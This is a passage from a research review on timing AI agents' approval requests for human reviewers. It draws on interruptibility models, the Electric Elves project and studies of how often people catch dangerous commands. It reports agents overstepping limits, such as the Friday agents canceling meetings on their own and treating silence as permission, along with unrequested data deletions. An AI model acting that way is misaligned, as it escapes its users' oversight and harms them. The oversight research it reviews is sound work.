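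It is difficult to ask about the same moment twice. A second probe two minutes later may find the person in a different state, especially if their state changes every 17 seconds, and the calculation would count that change as an error. Having people tag the same video again a week later avoids this problem. Neither method detects errors that people repeat, such as always claiming to be busy.

A model can also allow for label errors explicitly. Let p be the true probability that the person is busy, a the chance that a busy moment gets the label "free", and b the chance that a free moment gets the label "busy". The probability q of seeing a "busy" label is then

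q = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b, so p = (q − b) / (1 − a − b).

In the example with 100 probes, a is 0, b is 6/60 = 0.1, and q is 0.46. The formula gives p = 0.36 / 0.9 = 0.40, which is correct. But the researcher has to estimate a and b, for example by checking a sample of labels against video. The correction also assumes that errors are equally common in all free moments. If they occur mostly during training videos, it will subtract too little there and too much everywhere else.

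Another remedy is to label unanswered probes "not known" instead of guessing, and to report accuracy as a range. If a model is right on 60 of 74 answered probes and 26 more went unanswered, its accuracy on all 100 is between 60 and 86 percent. This range assumes nothing about the missing answers, but it is wide, and the model still has no labels to learn from for those 26 moments, which may matter most.

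Some reactions fall between an answer and silence. Turner, Allen and Whitaker, in *Reachable but not Receptive* (2017), recorded how far phone users went in responding to notifications from a to-do list app. In 13 percent of 10,059 cases, people began to respond, for instance by unlocking the phone, but never opened the item. The usual method would label these people unreachable. The difference matters for a scheduler because someone who looks at an approval request and puts it off is in a different situation from someone who never saw it.

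Finally, a model can report the probability that a person is busy instead of a verdict. The probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the person is busy, so that the person is busy in about 70 percent of the moments given a probability of 0.7. Calibration matters because the expected cost of an interruption is calculated from the probability. If an interruption costs $1 when the person is busy and nothing otherwise, a model that reports 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7 overstates the expected cost by 20 cents, even though both probabilities lead to the same verdict, "busy".

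A model's overall accuracy doesn't show how many non-interruptible moments it misses. In Fogarty and colleagues' experiment with programmers, a model that called people interruptible at a probability of 0.617 or more was 71.8 percent accurate and identified 67.5 percent of the non-interruptible moments. With a cutoff of 0.372, it was still 71.6 percent accurate but identified only 45.7 percent of them. Fogarty and colleagues chose 0.617 because it gave the highest accuracy. The best cutoff for a well-calibrated model should be near 0.5, so this model may have been overestimating how interruptible people were, although 475 observations are too few to be sure.

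Calibration does not remove label noise, because researchers check it against the same labels. In the example with 100 probes, a model calibrated to the labels would predict an average busy probability of 46 percent, when the true rate is 40 percent. A model that predicted 46 percent at every moment would also be perfectly calibrated to the labels, but it would not help in choosing between moments.

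### Why a label about messages may not fit an approval request

BusyBody's labels refer to a standard interruption, such as an email or instant-message alert. People can glance at an alert and return to what they were doing, but an approval request requires a decision. So a label that is right for messages can be wrong for approval requests, in either direction. Someone waiting for a meeting to start may welcome a message but be unable to look at the files an agent wants to delete. A developer working on those files may click "Busy" and still be able to judge the request within seconds.

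The phone experiment by Fischer and colleagues shows that the demands of an interruption can affect whether people do what it asks. Every notification had the same neutral text, "new activity request", so people learned what they had to do only after opening it. They completed 78 percent of the multiple-choice questions, 72 percent of the questions that needed a typed answer and 67 percent of the photo requests. One participant pointed out that photographing the person opposite in a meeting would not be acceptable. Asking people whether it was a good moment for "a notification" could not have captured these differences.

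In an earlier experiment with text messages, Fischer, Yee and colleagues (2010) found that people's receptivity depended on a message's content and not on when it arrived. If the same were true of approval requests, a scheduler that used only the person's state would achieve little. Unlike those messages, approval requests hold up work, so the result may not apply to them, but it is a good reason to collect labels for approval requests separately.

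Response time is especially hard to interpret for these requests. A scheduler should at least record separately how long the person takes to open a request and how long they then take to decide, as Fischer, Greenhalgh and Benford did. A long delay before opening suggests that the request came at a bad moment. A very quick decision may mean that the request was simple, or that the person approved it without reading it.

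A probe could use a more specific question, such as "Could you judge a request to delete files right now?" The question would need to specify the action because people disagree about which actions are risky. The answer would still show only whether the person felt able to judge the request. A tester has to use planted test requests to find out whether the person would refuse a bad one.

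## Letting users correct the model

People change projects, hours and habits, so a model trained only once becomes less accurate. A scheduler can start with a model trained on other people, keep retraining a personal model on the user's corrections, and rely more on the personal model as corrections accumulate.

### From a shared model to a personal one

BusyBody averages the predictions of a ready-made "seed" model and a personal one. Horvitz and colleagues explain that the weight shifts toward the personal model as it gains cases and becomes more competent, but they give no formula. A simple version would be

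p = w × p_personal + (1 − w) × p_seed, with w = n / (n + 50).

Here p_personal and p_seed are the two models' probabilities that the person is busy, and n is the number of cases the user has supplied. The constant 50, chosen only for illustration, is the number of cases at which the two models get equal weight.

Suppose the seed model gives a 0.2 chance that the user is busy at 12:30, because most people are free at lunch. This user writes during lunch, so their personal model gives 0.8.

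| Cases from the user | Weight of personal model | Combined probability of busy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

If interrupting a busy person costs $1 and interrupting a free one costs nothing, the expected cost at 12:30 rises from 20 to 68 cents, though in practice the personal prediction would also change along the way. A smaller constant could let a few unusual days dominate, while a larger one would make the user correct the same mistake for longer. A scheduler might do better to count only cases that resemble the current moment, since 200 cases may include only two from lunchtime.

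Even a little personal history helps in a related task. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether people would let an agent share particular data, using their own past decisions and those of similar users. With no personal history, the model wrongly predicted consent for 30.6 percent of the requests that people would refuse. That fell to 25.4 percent with decisions from one to four of the person's earlier queries, and to 15.2 percent with four to sixteen.

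Overall accuracy with the full history was 85.1 percent, compared with a base rate of 69 percent. The test used only decisions that people had marked "always" or "never", which are probably easier to predict than hesitant ones. The test also concerned what people allow, not when they can be interrupted.

### Forms of correction

A threshold slider is the simplest control. The user sets the expected cost above which the scheduler holds requests, and the change takes effect immediately. But a slider cannot change how the model ranks moments. Suppose the model puts the expected cost at 70 cents on Friday afternoons, when the user is free, and at 60 cents during design work, when they are busy. Any threshold that lets requests through on Friday afternoons also lets them through during design work.

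BusyBody's "For this long…" buttons correct the model itself, because one click labels a whole stretch of time. The scheduler should not count that click as many independent answers. If it split a two-hour label into 120 one-minute cases, the formula above would give the personal model a weight of 0.71 after a single click.

Pressing "not now" on a delivered request takes even less effort. It is also a response to a real approval request, whereas the answer to a probe is about an imaginary message. However, it doesn't show why the user wants to wait.

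Written rules, such as "never show requests while I am presenting", work from the first day without examples. But the rules people write often still require the agent to ask. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without software backgrounds to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules.

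Over a simulated day of 18 actions, people with rules saw 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18 for those who approved every action. Five of the seven prompts avoided were for actions that ran automatically because no rule covered them, so the rules eliminated only about two. People with rules also blocked a smaller share of the actions that went beyond the agent's task, by 20 percentage points. Rules about timing may be easier to write than rules about actions, but Yan did not test them.

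An editable explanation lets the user correct the reasoning behind a decision. A scheduler might say it delivered a request because the user had closed a document and had no meeting until two. If the user replies that closing a document usually means opening the next one, the correction applies to every similar moment. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a programming agent that offers something close to this. The agent briefly explains each check-in, and developers can inspect the preferences it has learned and revoke one for a particular group of files without losing the rest.

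*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) also argues that personalization should be "correctable and legible", partly because people may be uncomfortable with an assistant that seems to infer too much too soon. But an explanation of a prediction has to match how the model calculated it. The later version of BusyBody used 48 inputs, so if an explanation named only one, a user might correct that input and barely change the prediction.

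### Choosing when to ask for a label

Users tend to correct a scheduler when it has annoyed them, so it also has to ask them about other moments. Kapoor and Horvitz compared four policies for timing these questions in their two-week study of BusyBody. They recruited 44 people at their company, randomly assigned 11 to each policy, and analyzed data from 37.

The random policy sent four probes an hour by default. The uncertainty policy sent one whenever the model's estimated probability that the person was busy was between 0.25 and 0.75. The decision-theoretic policy sent one when the expected benefit of the answer exceeded the burden of asking. A fourth policy added forgetting, setting aside old labels that did not fit the current context and restoring them if they became useful again. Every participant also received two random probes an hour, used only to test the models.

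| Policy | Training probes per day | Answered "busy" | Accuracy after two weeks | Annoyance (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.4 | 73% | 65.8% | 7.4 |
| Uncertainty | 19.7 | 64% | 62.8% | 6.4 |
| Decision-theoretic | 16.2 | 63% | 71.0% | 6.2 |
| Decision-theoretic with forgetting | 4.7 | 47% | 69.8% | 4.9 |

The policy with forgetting was about as accurate as the others but used far fewer training probes. It sent an average of 36 per person, almost all of them in the first week, while the random policy sent 256. None of the accuracies is impressive compared with the roughly 73 percent that always guessing "busy" would probably have scored.

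Participants could not tell test probes from training probes, so the difference they experienced was smaller than it appears in the table. Counting both kinds, an eight-hour day would include about 21 probes with forgetting and 37 with the random policy. Cutting probes by less than half was apparently enough to lower annoyance from 7.4 to 4.9.

Kapoor and Horvitz (2012), in *On Discarding, Caching, and Recalling Samples in Active Learning*, a paper first presented in 2007, set out the calculation behind the decision-theoretic policies:

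value of probing = k × Δ − C

Here k is the number of future cases that the model will classify, Δ is the expected reduction in the cost of errors per case, and C is the cost of the probe. To estimate Δ, the program calculates the expected cost of the model's errors on a set of recent cases. It then works out what that cost would be if the user answered "busy" or "not busy", and weights the two results by the current probability of each answer.

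In the field study, treating a busy person as free cost $2, and the reverse error cost $1. A probe cost $2 if the person was busy and $1 if not. Suppose the probability of busy is 0.4 and errors currently cost 40 cents per case. The model's estimate of that figure would fall to 31 cents after a "busy" answer and 36 cents after a "not busy" answer, for a weighted average of 34 cents. Δ is therefore 6 cents. Over 30 future cases, the expected saving is $1.80, while the expected cost of the probe is 0.4 × $2 + 0.6 × $1 = $1.40. The value of probing is the difference, 40 cents, so the program asks. If Δ were 3 cents, the program would not ask, because the expected saving would be only 90 cents.

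The program uses a similar calculation to decide which labels to forget. It sets a label aside if it estimates that errors on recent cases would do less harm without that label. Kapoor and Horvitz tested this by replaying two BusyBody users' data. For a program manager, forgetting cut the number of probes from 109 to 35 and raised accuracy from 66 to 68 percent. For a developer, it cut probes from 39 to 12, but accuracy fell from 89 to 86 percent.

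The calculation can seriously undervalue asking the person when the model is confidently wrong, because it estimates the cost of errors from the model's own probabilities. If the model gives a 0.98 probability that the person is busy, the expected cost of treating them as busy is only 2 cents per case. An answer could save at most 60 cents over 30 such cases, while the probe costs $1.98. The program will therefore skip the probe, even if the person is actually free most of the time.

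### Moments the scheduler never tries

A scheduler that learns only from reactions to delivered requests can get stuck on a wrong estimate. Suppose it estimates the probability that a developer is busy on Friday afternoons as (busy answers + 1) / (all answers + 2). It delivers every request for the first three weeks, then holds requests whenever the estimate is above 0.5. If a deadline keeps the developer busy on those three Fridays, and they answer "busy" to one request each time, the estimate is 4/5, or 0.8. The scheduler then holds Friday afternoon requests, so it gets no new answers and the estimate stays at 0.8 even after the deadline has passed.

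After the deadline, the developer is busy on only one Friday afternoon in five. But the scheduler no longer delivers anything on Friday afternoons, so it gets no new answers and its estimate stays at 0.8 indefinitely. The error would not show up in its records, because they contain no Friday on which the estimate was shown to be wrong.

Occasional random probes fix this. If the scheduler sends one question every Friday afternoon regardless of its estimate, five more answers would typically include one "busy" and four "free". The estimate would fall to 5/10, low enough for the scheduler to resume delivery and collect evidence as usual. If the original estimate was right, a few of the questions will be badly timed. At $1 per interruption and a true probability of 0.8, a weekly probe costs 80 cents on average.

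The scheduler should also record how likely it was to ask at each moment. Suppose it asks in all 30 half-hours that seem free and in one, picked at random, of the 10 that seem busy. The person is busy in 6 of the 30 and 4 of the 10, or 25 percent overall. The raw answers would average about 21 percent, because too few come from the half-hours that seemed busy. Counting each of those answers ten times gives the right figure on average, but any one estimate is unstable because it depends so heavily on a single answer.

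A system can also delay a probe until an interruption would be less disruptive and then ask about the earlier moment, as Kapoor and Horvitz suggest, though people will remember that moment somewhat less accurately.

An assistant can gather some evidence without asking the user a question. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant that offers help unasked. The researchers warn that if Coco learned only from accepted and rejected offers, it might intervene less and less and so receive less feedback. Coco therefore also searches its records for times when it stayed silent and the user later got stuck, repeated the same operation or asked an AI for help.

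Ten people used Coco for a week. Its F1 score, which combines the share of offers people welcomed with the share of needs it met, rose from 0.199 to 0.515. The study had no comparison group, and it counted a missed need only when someone explicitly asked for help, so the scores are probably too high. A scheduler for approval requests could use a similar signal. If a user opens the queue of held requests unprompted on a Friday afternoon, they may well be free, though they may also be worried about what the agent is doing.

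### When "not now" has nothing to do with the moment

A user may press "not now" because they dislike the request. Suppose one agent runs only in the afternoon and keeps asking to install packages that the user doesn't want. The user presses "not now" on eight of its ten requests, but on only one in ten of all other requests, at any time of day. If ten other requests also arrive in the afternoon, the user presses "not now" on 45 percent of afternoon requests and 10 percent of morning ones. A model that uses only the time of day will learn to avoid afternoons, even though the user is no busier then than in the morning.

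Including the type of request in the model would help separate the two effects. The scheduler could also offer separate buttons for "bad time", "refuse" and "stop asking about this", and learn about timing only from the first. People in a hurry may still press whichever button is closest. Silence is just as hard to interpret. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* points out that someone who ignores a suggestion may be physically occupied, with other people or uninterested.

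A user can also train the system to stop asking. Every "busy" click makes later interruptions less likely, so users have a reason to click it even when they aren't busy. Many people would be glad to see the questions end. In the BusyBody study, 24 of 36 survey respondents thought it would be better to limit them to a training phase of a few days.

Suppose someone answers "busy" to all 256 probes in two weeks, while the seed model gives a 0.3 probability that they are busy. With the weighting above, the combined probability is about 0.89 at every hour. Under bounded deferral, every request would then wait until the time limit and appear at an arbitrary moment. This timing is poor, but it is much better than the system learning to act without asking, because the user still sees the requests.

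### Agents that learn when to decide alone

This happened in Electric Elves, a project at the University of Southern California. Each member of a research group had an agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user for presentations and ordered lunch (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, 2011, first published in 2002).

At first, whenever Friday faced a decision, it recorded a dozen or so facts about the situation and asked the user which action they preferred and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning algorithm turned the answers into two decision trees, one for choosing an action and one for deciding whether to ask.

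Early tests were promising, but when Friday asked and got no reply, it waited indefinitely while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted on its own. Once the agents were running around the clock, Tambe's agent canceled a meeting with the division director because it had overgeneralized from its examples. It also volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give. Pynadath's agent canceled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. One agent postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

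The trees had learned what users usually chose, but did not account for how much harm a mistake would do. The five-minute limit made this worse because Friday treated silence as permission to act. The researchers replaced the trees with a Markov decision process, a planning method that compares sequences of actions by their expected benefits and drawbacks. Friday could now ask, wait, postpone the meeting to give the user more time, or decide. The planning method factored in the harm from a wrong decision, the inconvenience to waiting colleagues and the burden of contacting the user, and it ruled out postponing a meeting four or more times. Users could add rules, and some forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime.

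Ten people used the new version heavily from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Scerri and colleagues report that it never repeated the earlier catastrophic mistakes, and that its remaining errors were mostly asking a few minutes too early. They ran no controlled comparison, and the users included the researchers themselves. Some users adapted to the agents by coming to meetings a minute or two early, so that Friday would not decide they were late and postpone the meeting. Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008), in *Electric Elves*, list privacy, social norms and the question of how much agents should decide alone among the project's main lessons.

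Hedwig is a current counterpart to Friday. It learns when to check in from a developer's approvals, denials and corrections, starting from default settings and updating after each decision. Approvals may be careless, so it is risky to treat them as evidence that less checking is safe. The software enforces strict rules separately, so a run of approvals cannot override them.

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on 11 file changes, using invented histories of a cautious and a permissive developer. A language model labeled four of the changes as needing a check-in for the cautious developer. Hedwig stopped at all four and at two others, while Claude Code, which was given the same preferences in written instructions, stopped at only two of the four. For the permissive developer, Hedwig made four unnecessary stops and Claude Code made none. The test is too small to show which approach is better,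 and no real developer took part.

Overgeneralizing, which caused two of Friday's worst mistakes, is still a problem. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents with memory could learn when a user wants them to ask, confirm or act alone. The four simulated users, modeled on television characters, had separate preferences for work and personal life and changed five of those preferences over four months.

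Systems that searched stored memories for relevant entries did no better than systems with no memory. Keeping notes in files improved accuracy, but the agents then applied preferences outside the context where they had learned them. All the systems did poorly when preferences changed. A scheduler should therefore store each correction with its date, the project and the kind of request, so that a "not now" from a deadline week in March does not delay a different agent's request in June.

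## Checking whether a free person is also a careful reviewer

Timing approval requests by interruptibility relies on the assumption that people review more carefully when they mind an interruption less. In several relevant experiments, researchers measured how people responded to a warning or request at different moments.

### What paid testers caught

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, the study replaced the command shown in one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew that the study was evaluating them, but not which behavior it measured.

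Only 143 testers refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6 percent. Auto mode's second model blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed only six that testers refused. Both the testers and the model allowed the remaining 110. Adding the testers' refusals would have raised auto mode's catch rate by less than one percentage point.

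The testers' catch rate also fell over the session, from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's catch rate stayed flat.

Anthropic did not report how busy the testers were, so the experiment does not directly show how interruptibility affects review. But answering prompts was part of their paid work, and they presumably had few other demands on their attention. A model of interruptibility would probably have classified most of them as free to answer, yet about six in seven testers approved the dangerous command.

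The catch rate on people's own projects could be higher or lower. The testers had no code of their own at stake, which may have made them careless. But they knew someone was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an agent's real mistake can look reasonable, like the deletion of shared branches in the earlier example.

The comparison with auto mode is also incomplete because Anthropic does not say how many harmless prompts the testers refused or auto mode blocked. A check that blocked everything would have a catch rate of 100 percent. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and it published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. But he wants more independent confirmation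 of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode resists prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads).

The fall from 17 to 5 percent is the most useful result for a scheduler, which can easily count recent requests. But Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If it always appeared after, say, thirty minutes, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would mostly be those who clicked through quickly, and they might have missed the command at the start of the session too.

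Human review is still necessary with auto mode, which missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and a careful reviewer matters most for those requests.

### Approvals in real projects

Anthropic also examined sessions from people's own work in May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of sessions in auto mode. Auto mode was optional at the time, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

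Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, having earlier reported 93 percent. These percentages exclude requests that users have chosen not to see. Sixty-two percent of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

Timing could explain part of this difference. An agent typically presents a plan soon after the user has described the task, when the user is still thinking about it. A permission prompt can arrive an hour later, when the user has moved on to something else. But plans also differ from permission prompts in content. A plan describes the agent's choices in ordinary language, and a user may reject it because they prefer another approach, not because they caught a dangerous action. To isolate the effect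 of timing, an experimenter has to show people the same kind of request at different moments.

### Security messages during and between tasks

*More Harm Than Good?* (Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) describes two experiments of this kind with security messages. In the first, 24 people learned which permissions a browser extension should not have, and were quizzed until they classified every permission correctly. Each person then accepted or rejected 54 permission warnings in a brain scanner. A third of the warnings appeared while the person was holding a seven-digit code in memory, a third after the person had recalled the code, and a third without any memory task.

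Of the 432 warnings in each condition, people answered 99 (22.9 percent) wrongly while holding the code in memory, 38 (8.8 percent) after recalling it and 32 (7.4 percent) with no memory task. The difference between 38 and 32 is not statistically significant, so people judged warnings about as well right after the memory task as they did without one.

Everyone had passed the same quiz and took part in all three conditions, so differences in knowledge cannot explain the result. The scans suggest that people failed to retrieve what they had learned. While they held the code, they showed less activity in the medial temporal lobe, a part of the brain involved in recalling facts. People whose activity dropped more also tended to make more additional mistakes, although 24 people is a small sample for such a correlation.

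These error rates apparently combine malicious warnings that people accepted with harmless ones that they rejected. Jenkins and colleagues do not report the two kinds of mistake separately, so readers cannot tell how often people caught the malicious warnings.

In the second experiment, 856 people recruited online watched a 30-second video and then summarized it on another website. Each person saw one copy of a real Chrome browser message asking for permission to remove unwanted software. The message appeared at one of nine moments.

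| When the message appeared | Share who ignored it |
|---|---|
| While waiting for a page to load | 22.1% |
| While waiting for the site to process the video | 24.5% |
| Just after the video | 43.8% |
| When the first page loaded | 44.8% |
| When switching to the second website | 46.3% |
| While moving the mouse to close the window | 74.5% |
| While typing | 77.9% |
| During the video | 79.4% |
| While transferring a confirmation code | 87.2% |

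People were most likely to respond while waiting for something, more so than when moving from one activity to the next. A scheduler could look for similar waits in a developer's day, such as when code is compiling or a file is uploading.

After the task, Jenkins and colleagues asked people whether they had been busy with other things when the message appeared. People reported being less busy at each of the five better moments than at the other four, which supports the assumption that people pay more attention when they feel free. But because people answered afterwards, someone who had ignored the message may have inferred that they had been busy.

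Ignoring an approval request is also different from approving it carelessly, because an ignored request leaves the agent idle but lets nothing dangerous through. In a pilot test by Jenkins and colleagues, some people dismissed the message because they suspected it was malware, so the study counted only whether people responded, not which button they chose. Dismissing the message for that reason was careful, even though the message was genuine.

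Mouse movements provide some indirect evidence of care. People who responded at the better moments moved the mouse more slowly and less directly, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they were reading.

### Requests that look legitimate

Williams, Morgan and Joinson (2017), in *Press accept to update now*, measured whether people accepted fraudulent messages. They asked 87 students to memorize strings of nine letters and numbers. On nine of the 36 trials, a software update message appeared before the students could write the string down. Three messages looked genuine, three imitated a real company's messages but contained a spelling error and a wrong web address, and three named no sender.

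The students later saw the same nine messages in a questionnaire, which asked whether they would ordinarily accept each one and why.

| Type of message | Accepted during the memory task | Accepted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine-looking | 66% | 72% |
| Imitation with errors | 63% | 55% |
| No named sender | 56% | 27% |

Only the change for messages with no named sender was statistically significant. Even that change is probably larger than a scheduler could achieve by waiting for a better moment, because the questionnaire always came second, the students could take as long as they liked, and having to give reasons may have made them more suspicious.

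Despite these advantages, the students accepted more than half of the imitations. Asking at a better moment may help people notice a plainly odd request without helping them find a small error in a plausible one. A long command with one wrong folder name is more like the imitations, so good timing alone may not make people much more likely to catch the error.

During the memory task, the students spent five to six seconds on each message. The messages averaged about 50 words, so most students cannot have read them in full at an ordinary pace. A scheduler could similarly compare the length of an approval request with the time a person takes to answer it.

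### Interruptions at task boundaries

People often cite studies of task boundaries to argue for delivering messages between two pieces of work, but these studies mostly measure harm to the interrupted task. When Iqbal and Bailey tested their model on new tasks, people typically took about 0.5 seconds to resume work after interruptions the model had classified as slightly disruptive, about 1.0 seconds after moderately disruptive ones, and 1.7 seconds after highly disruptive ones.

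At each interruption in that experiment, people read about shares they supposedly owned and news about the company, then decided whether to buy more, sell or do nothing. Iqbal and Bailey did not score these decisions, so their results show that people got back to work faster after a well-timed interruption, but not whether they made better decisions during it.

In an earlier experiment, the same research group found a benefit in how people felt. *A Method, System, and Tools for Intelligent Interruption Management* (Adamczyk, Iqbal and Bailey, 2005) explains that people first divided example tasks, such as editing a document or searching the web, into steps. The researchers then treated the boundaries between steps that people agreed on most as the best moments to interrupt.

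Interruptions at those boundaries caused less annoyance, frustration and mental effort than interruptions at the predicted worst moments, but objective measures did not improve. If approval requests worked the same way, users could rate a scheduler much higher without reviewing any more carefully.

### Time of day and tiredness

A scheduler might also hold important requests until the morning or after lunch, on the theory that people decide less well after making many decisions. This theory is called decision fatigue, and researchers disagree about how important it is.

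The best-known evidence comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), in which Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso studied Israeli parole rulings. The study covered more than 1,000 rulings by eight judges over 50 days, according to Columbia Business School's *How extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking* (2011). The share of favorable rulings fell from about 65 percent at the start of each session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65 percent after a food break.

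*Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* notes that critics have suggested the judges ordered their cases by difficulty. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used simulations to argue that the effect is smaller than it appears. A false effect can arise if favorable rulings take longer than refusals. Suppose a favorable ruling takes seven minutes, a refusal takes five, and a judge has six minutes left before lunch. If the judge avoids starting a case that will not fit, they will hear only a likely refusal. Favorable rulings will then disappear before lunch even if the judge is not tired.

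Studies of clinicians face similar problems. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about two million visits to Israeli military clinics. Doctors granted sick leave in 12.4 percent of visits between 8 and 9 a.m., but in 8.0 percent of visits after 4 p.m. Gutman and colleagues interpret the decline as decision fatigue, but it could also occur because soldiers who wake up ill go to the clinic first thing. Antibiotic prescriptions for respiratory infections showed no consistent trend, although an earlier study by Linder and colleagues found that doctors prescribed more antibiotics as a shift went on.

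In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) separated tiredness from the time of day. They studied a Swedish medical advice line, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care, and fixed their analysis plan before they had access to the data. In the afternoon, nurses nearing the end of a morning shift worked alongside nurses who had just arrived, and calls reached both groups essentially at random. The first group had been at work for 6.5 hours on average, and the second for just over half an hour.

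The researchers predicted that tired nurses would rate calls as more urgent and would more often choose their own most common rating for that type of call. They tested both predictions on 9,648 calls from the overlap between shifts, and again on calls just before and after breaks. In all four tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if tiredness had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

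The same data would have supported decision fatigue if the researchers had looked only at the time of day. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8 percent of calls around 8 a.m. and 19.3 percent around 6 p.m. Andersson and colleagues think the rate probably rose because the mix of calls changes during the day. A scheduler's records could be misleading in the same way if agents request approval for riskier actions in the afternoon.

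Researchers still disagree about decision fatigue. Andersson and colleagues do not rule out a weaker effect, or one limited to certain kinds of work. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* still draws on 23 articles to explain how it arises and what it does. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* argues that neither objection to the parole study applies to its data on bank credit officers, who were assigned cases by an electronic system.

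The result for nurses may not carry over to approval requests. A nurse spends several minutes talking to each caller and handles about 21 calls in a typical shift, while a developer may answer 50 prompts in an afternoon with one click each. Andersson and colleagues also did not check whether the nurses' ratings were correct, so they would have missed a loss of accuracy that didn't change the overall pattern of ratings.

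Even if decision fatigue is real, it is hard to predict which answer a tired person will give. The parole judges and military doctors granted fewer requests as time went on, whereas Anthropic's testers approved more of the dangerous commands. One explanation is that tired people choose whatever takes the least effort, which for a permission prompt is usually to approve it.

The testers' falling catch rate may also have nothing to do with tiredness. After 50 harmless prompts, it is reasonable to expect the next one to be harmless too. Someone who estimates the chance of a bad request as (bad requests + 1) / (all requests + 2) would put it at about 8 percent after ten harmless prompts and 2 percent after fifty.

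A break would help a tired reviewer, but it would not change this expectation. If expectation is the main cause, holding the fifty-first request until after lunch will achieve little, and sending fewer harmless requests would be better.

### Signals that may predict careful review

The number of recent requests is the signal with the most direct support, because Anthropic measured the catch rate itself. A scheduler should count requests from all of a user's agents together. It should not assume that the count resets after a break or overnight, since Anthropic reported only on changes within a session.

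The experiments by Jenkins and colleagues suggest that a scheduler should avoid interrupting someone who is holding information in mind, such as when they are halfway through typing a sentence, and should favor moments when they are waiting. Desktop events can show that someone is typing or that a video is playing, but not that someone is thinking silently.

The security messages in those experiments were unrelated to the person's main task, but an approval request may concern the files a developer is working on. The best time to review it may then be one that an ordinary model of interruptibility would classify as a bad time to interrupt, as with the old branches in the earlier example.

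The evidence that people review more carefully when they have more time before their next meeting is more indirect. Three-quarters of people ignored the Chrome message when they were about to close the window, and the students in the update experiment rejected more of the suspicious messages when they could take their time. Someone with two minutes before a meeting probably behaves more like the people closing the window. A scheduler could use a short gap to ask for approval to run some tests, and wait for a longer gap to ask for approval to delete a list of forty branches. This signal is easy to try if the scheduler has access to the calendar.

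Time of day deserves little weight, because it is so easily confused with changes in the work itself.

None of these studies compared people's catch rate with a model's predictions of their interruptibility. Jenkins et al. and Williams et al. chose the moments themselves, and Anthropic reported only how far into the session each tester was. A scheduler should therefore estimate interruptibility and careful review separately. A developer who is free at 12:25 after approving forty requests that morning would score high on interruptibility but might score low on careful review. To find out how often the two estimates differ, a designer would have to plant test requests among those the scheduler sends to its own users.

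## Cutting the number of requests before timing them

Better timing moves approval requests to other parts of the day, but the user still has to answer all of them. Suppose a user gets 20 requests a day, each with an expected cost of 40 cents, for a total of $8. A scheduler that found moments half as costly would cut the total to $4. Dropping 15 of the requests would cut it to $2 without any need to predict interruptibility, even if the other five arrived at random times. The difficulty is choosing which 15 to drop, because nobody would review those actions, so they must already be harmless.

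Too many requests can also lead users to turn them off, and then a scheduler has no requests to time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports, 80 of which involved users who had let the agent act without asking for approval. Anthropic reports that 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. Nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that always allows some shell commands, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost any command.

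### Whether people review fewer requests more carefully

The falling catch rate among Anthropic's paid testers suggests that people review less closely as requests accumulate, but Anthropic did not vary the number of prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, still lists this effect as a hypothesis to test.

Yan's experiment comes closer to a test. One group of 34 people approved or refused all 18 actions in a simulated day. For another group of 44, a model approved eight actions that the task required, and the people decided the other ten themselves. Both groups judged the seven actions that went beyond the task. The first group refused 59.6 percent of these and the second refused 53.9 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

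Removing the eight harmless requests therefore did not noticeably improve review. But the whole study took participants about 11 minutes, and 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone. Also, more than a third of the actions were bad, so participants had more reason to expect the next one to be bad than a developer who has just approved fifty in a row.

### A simulated reviewer with limited capacity

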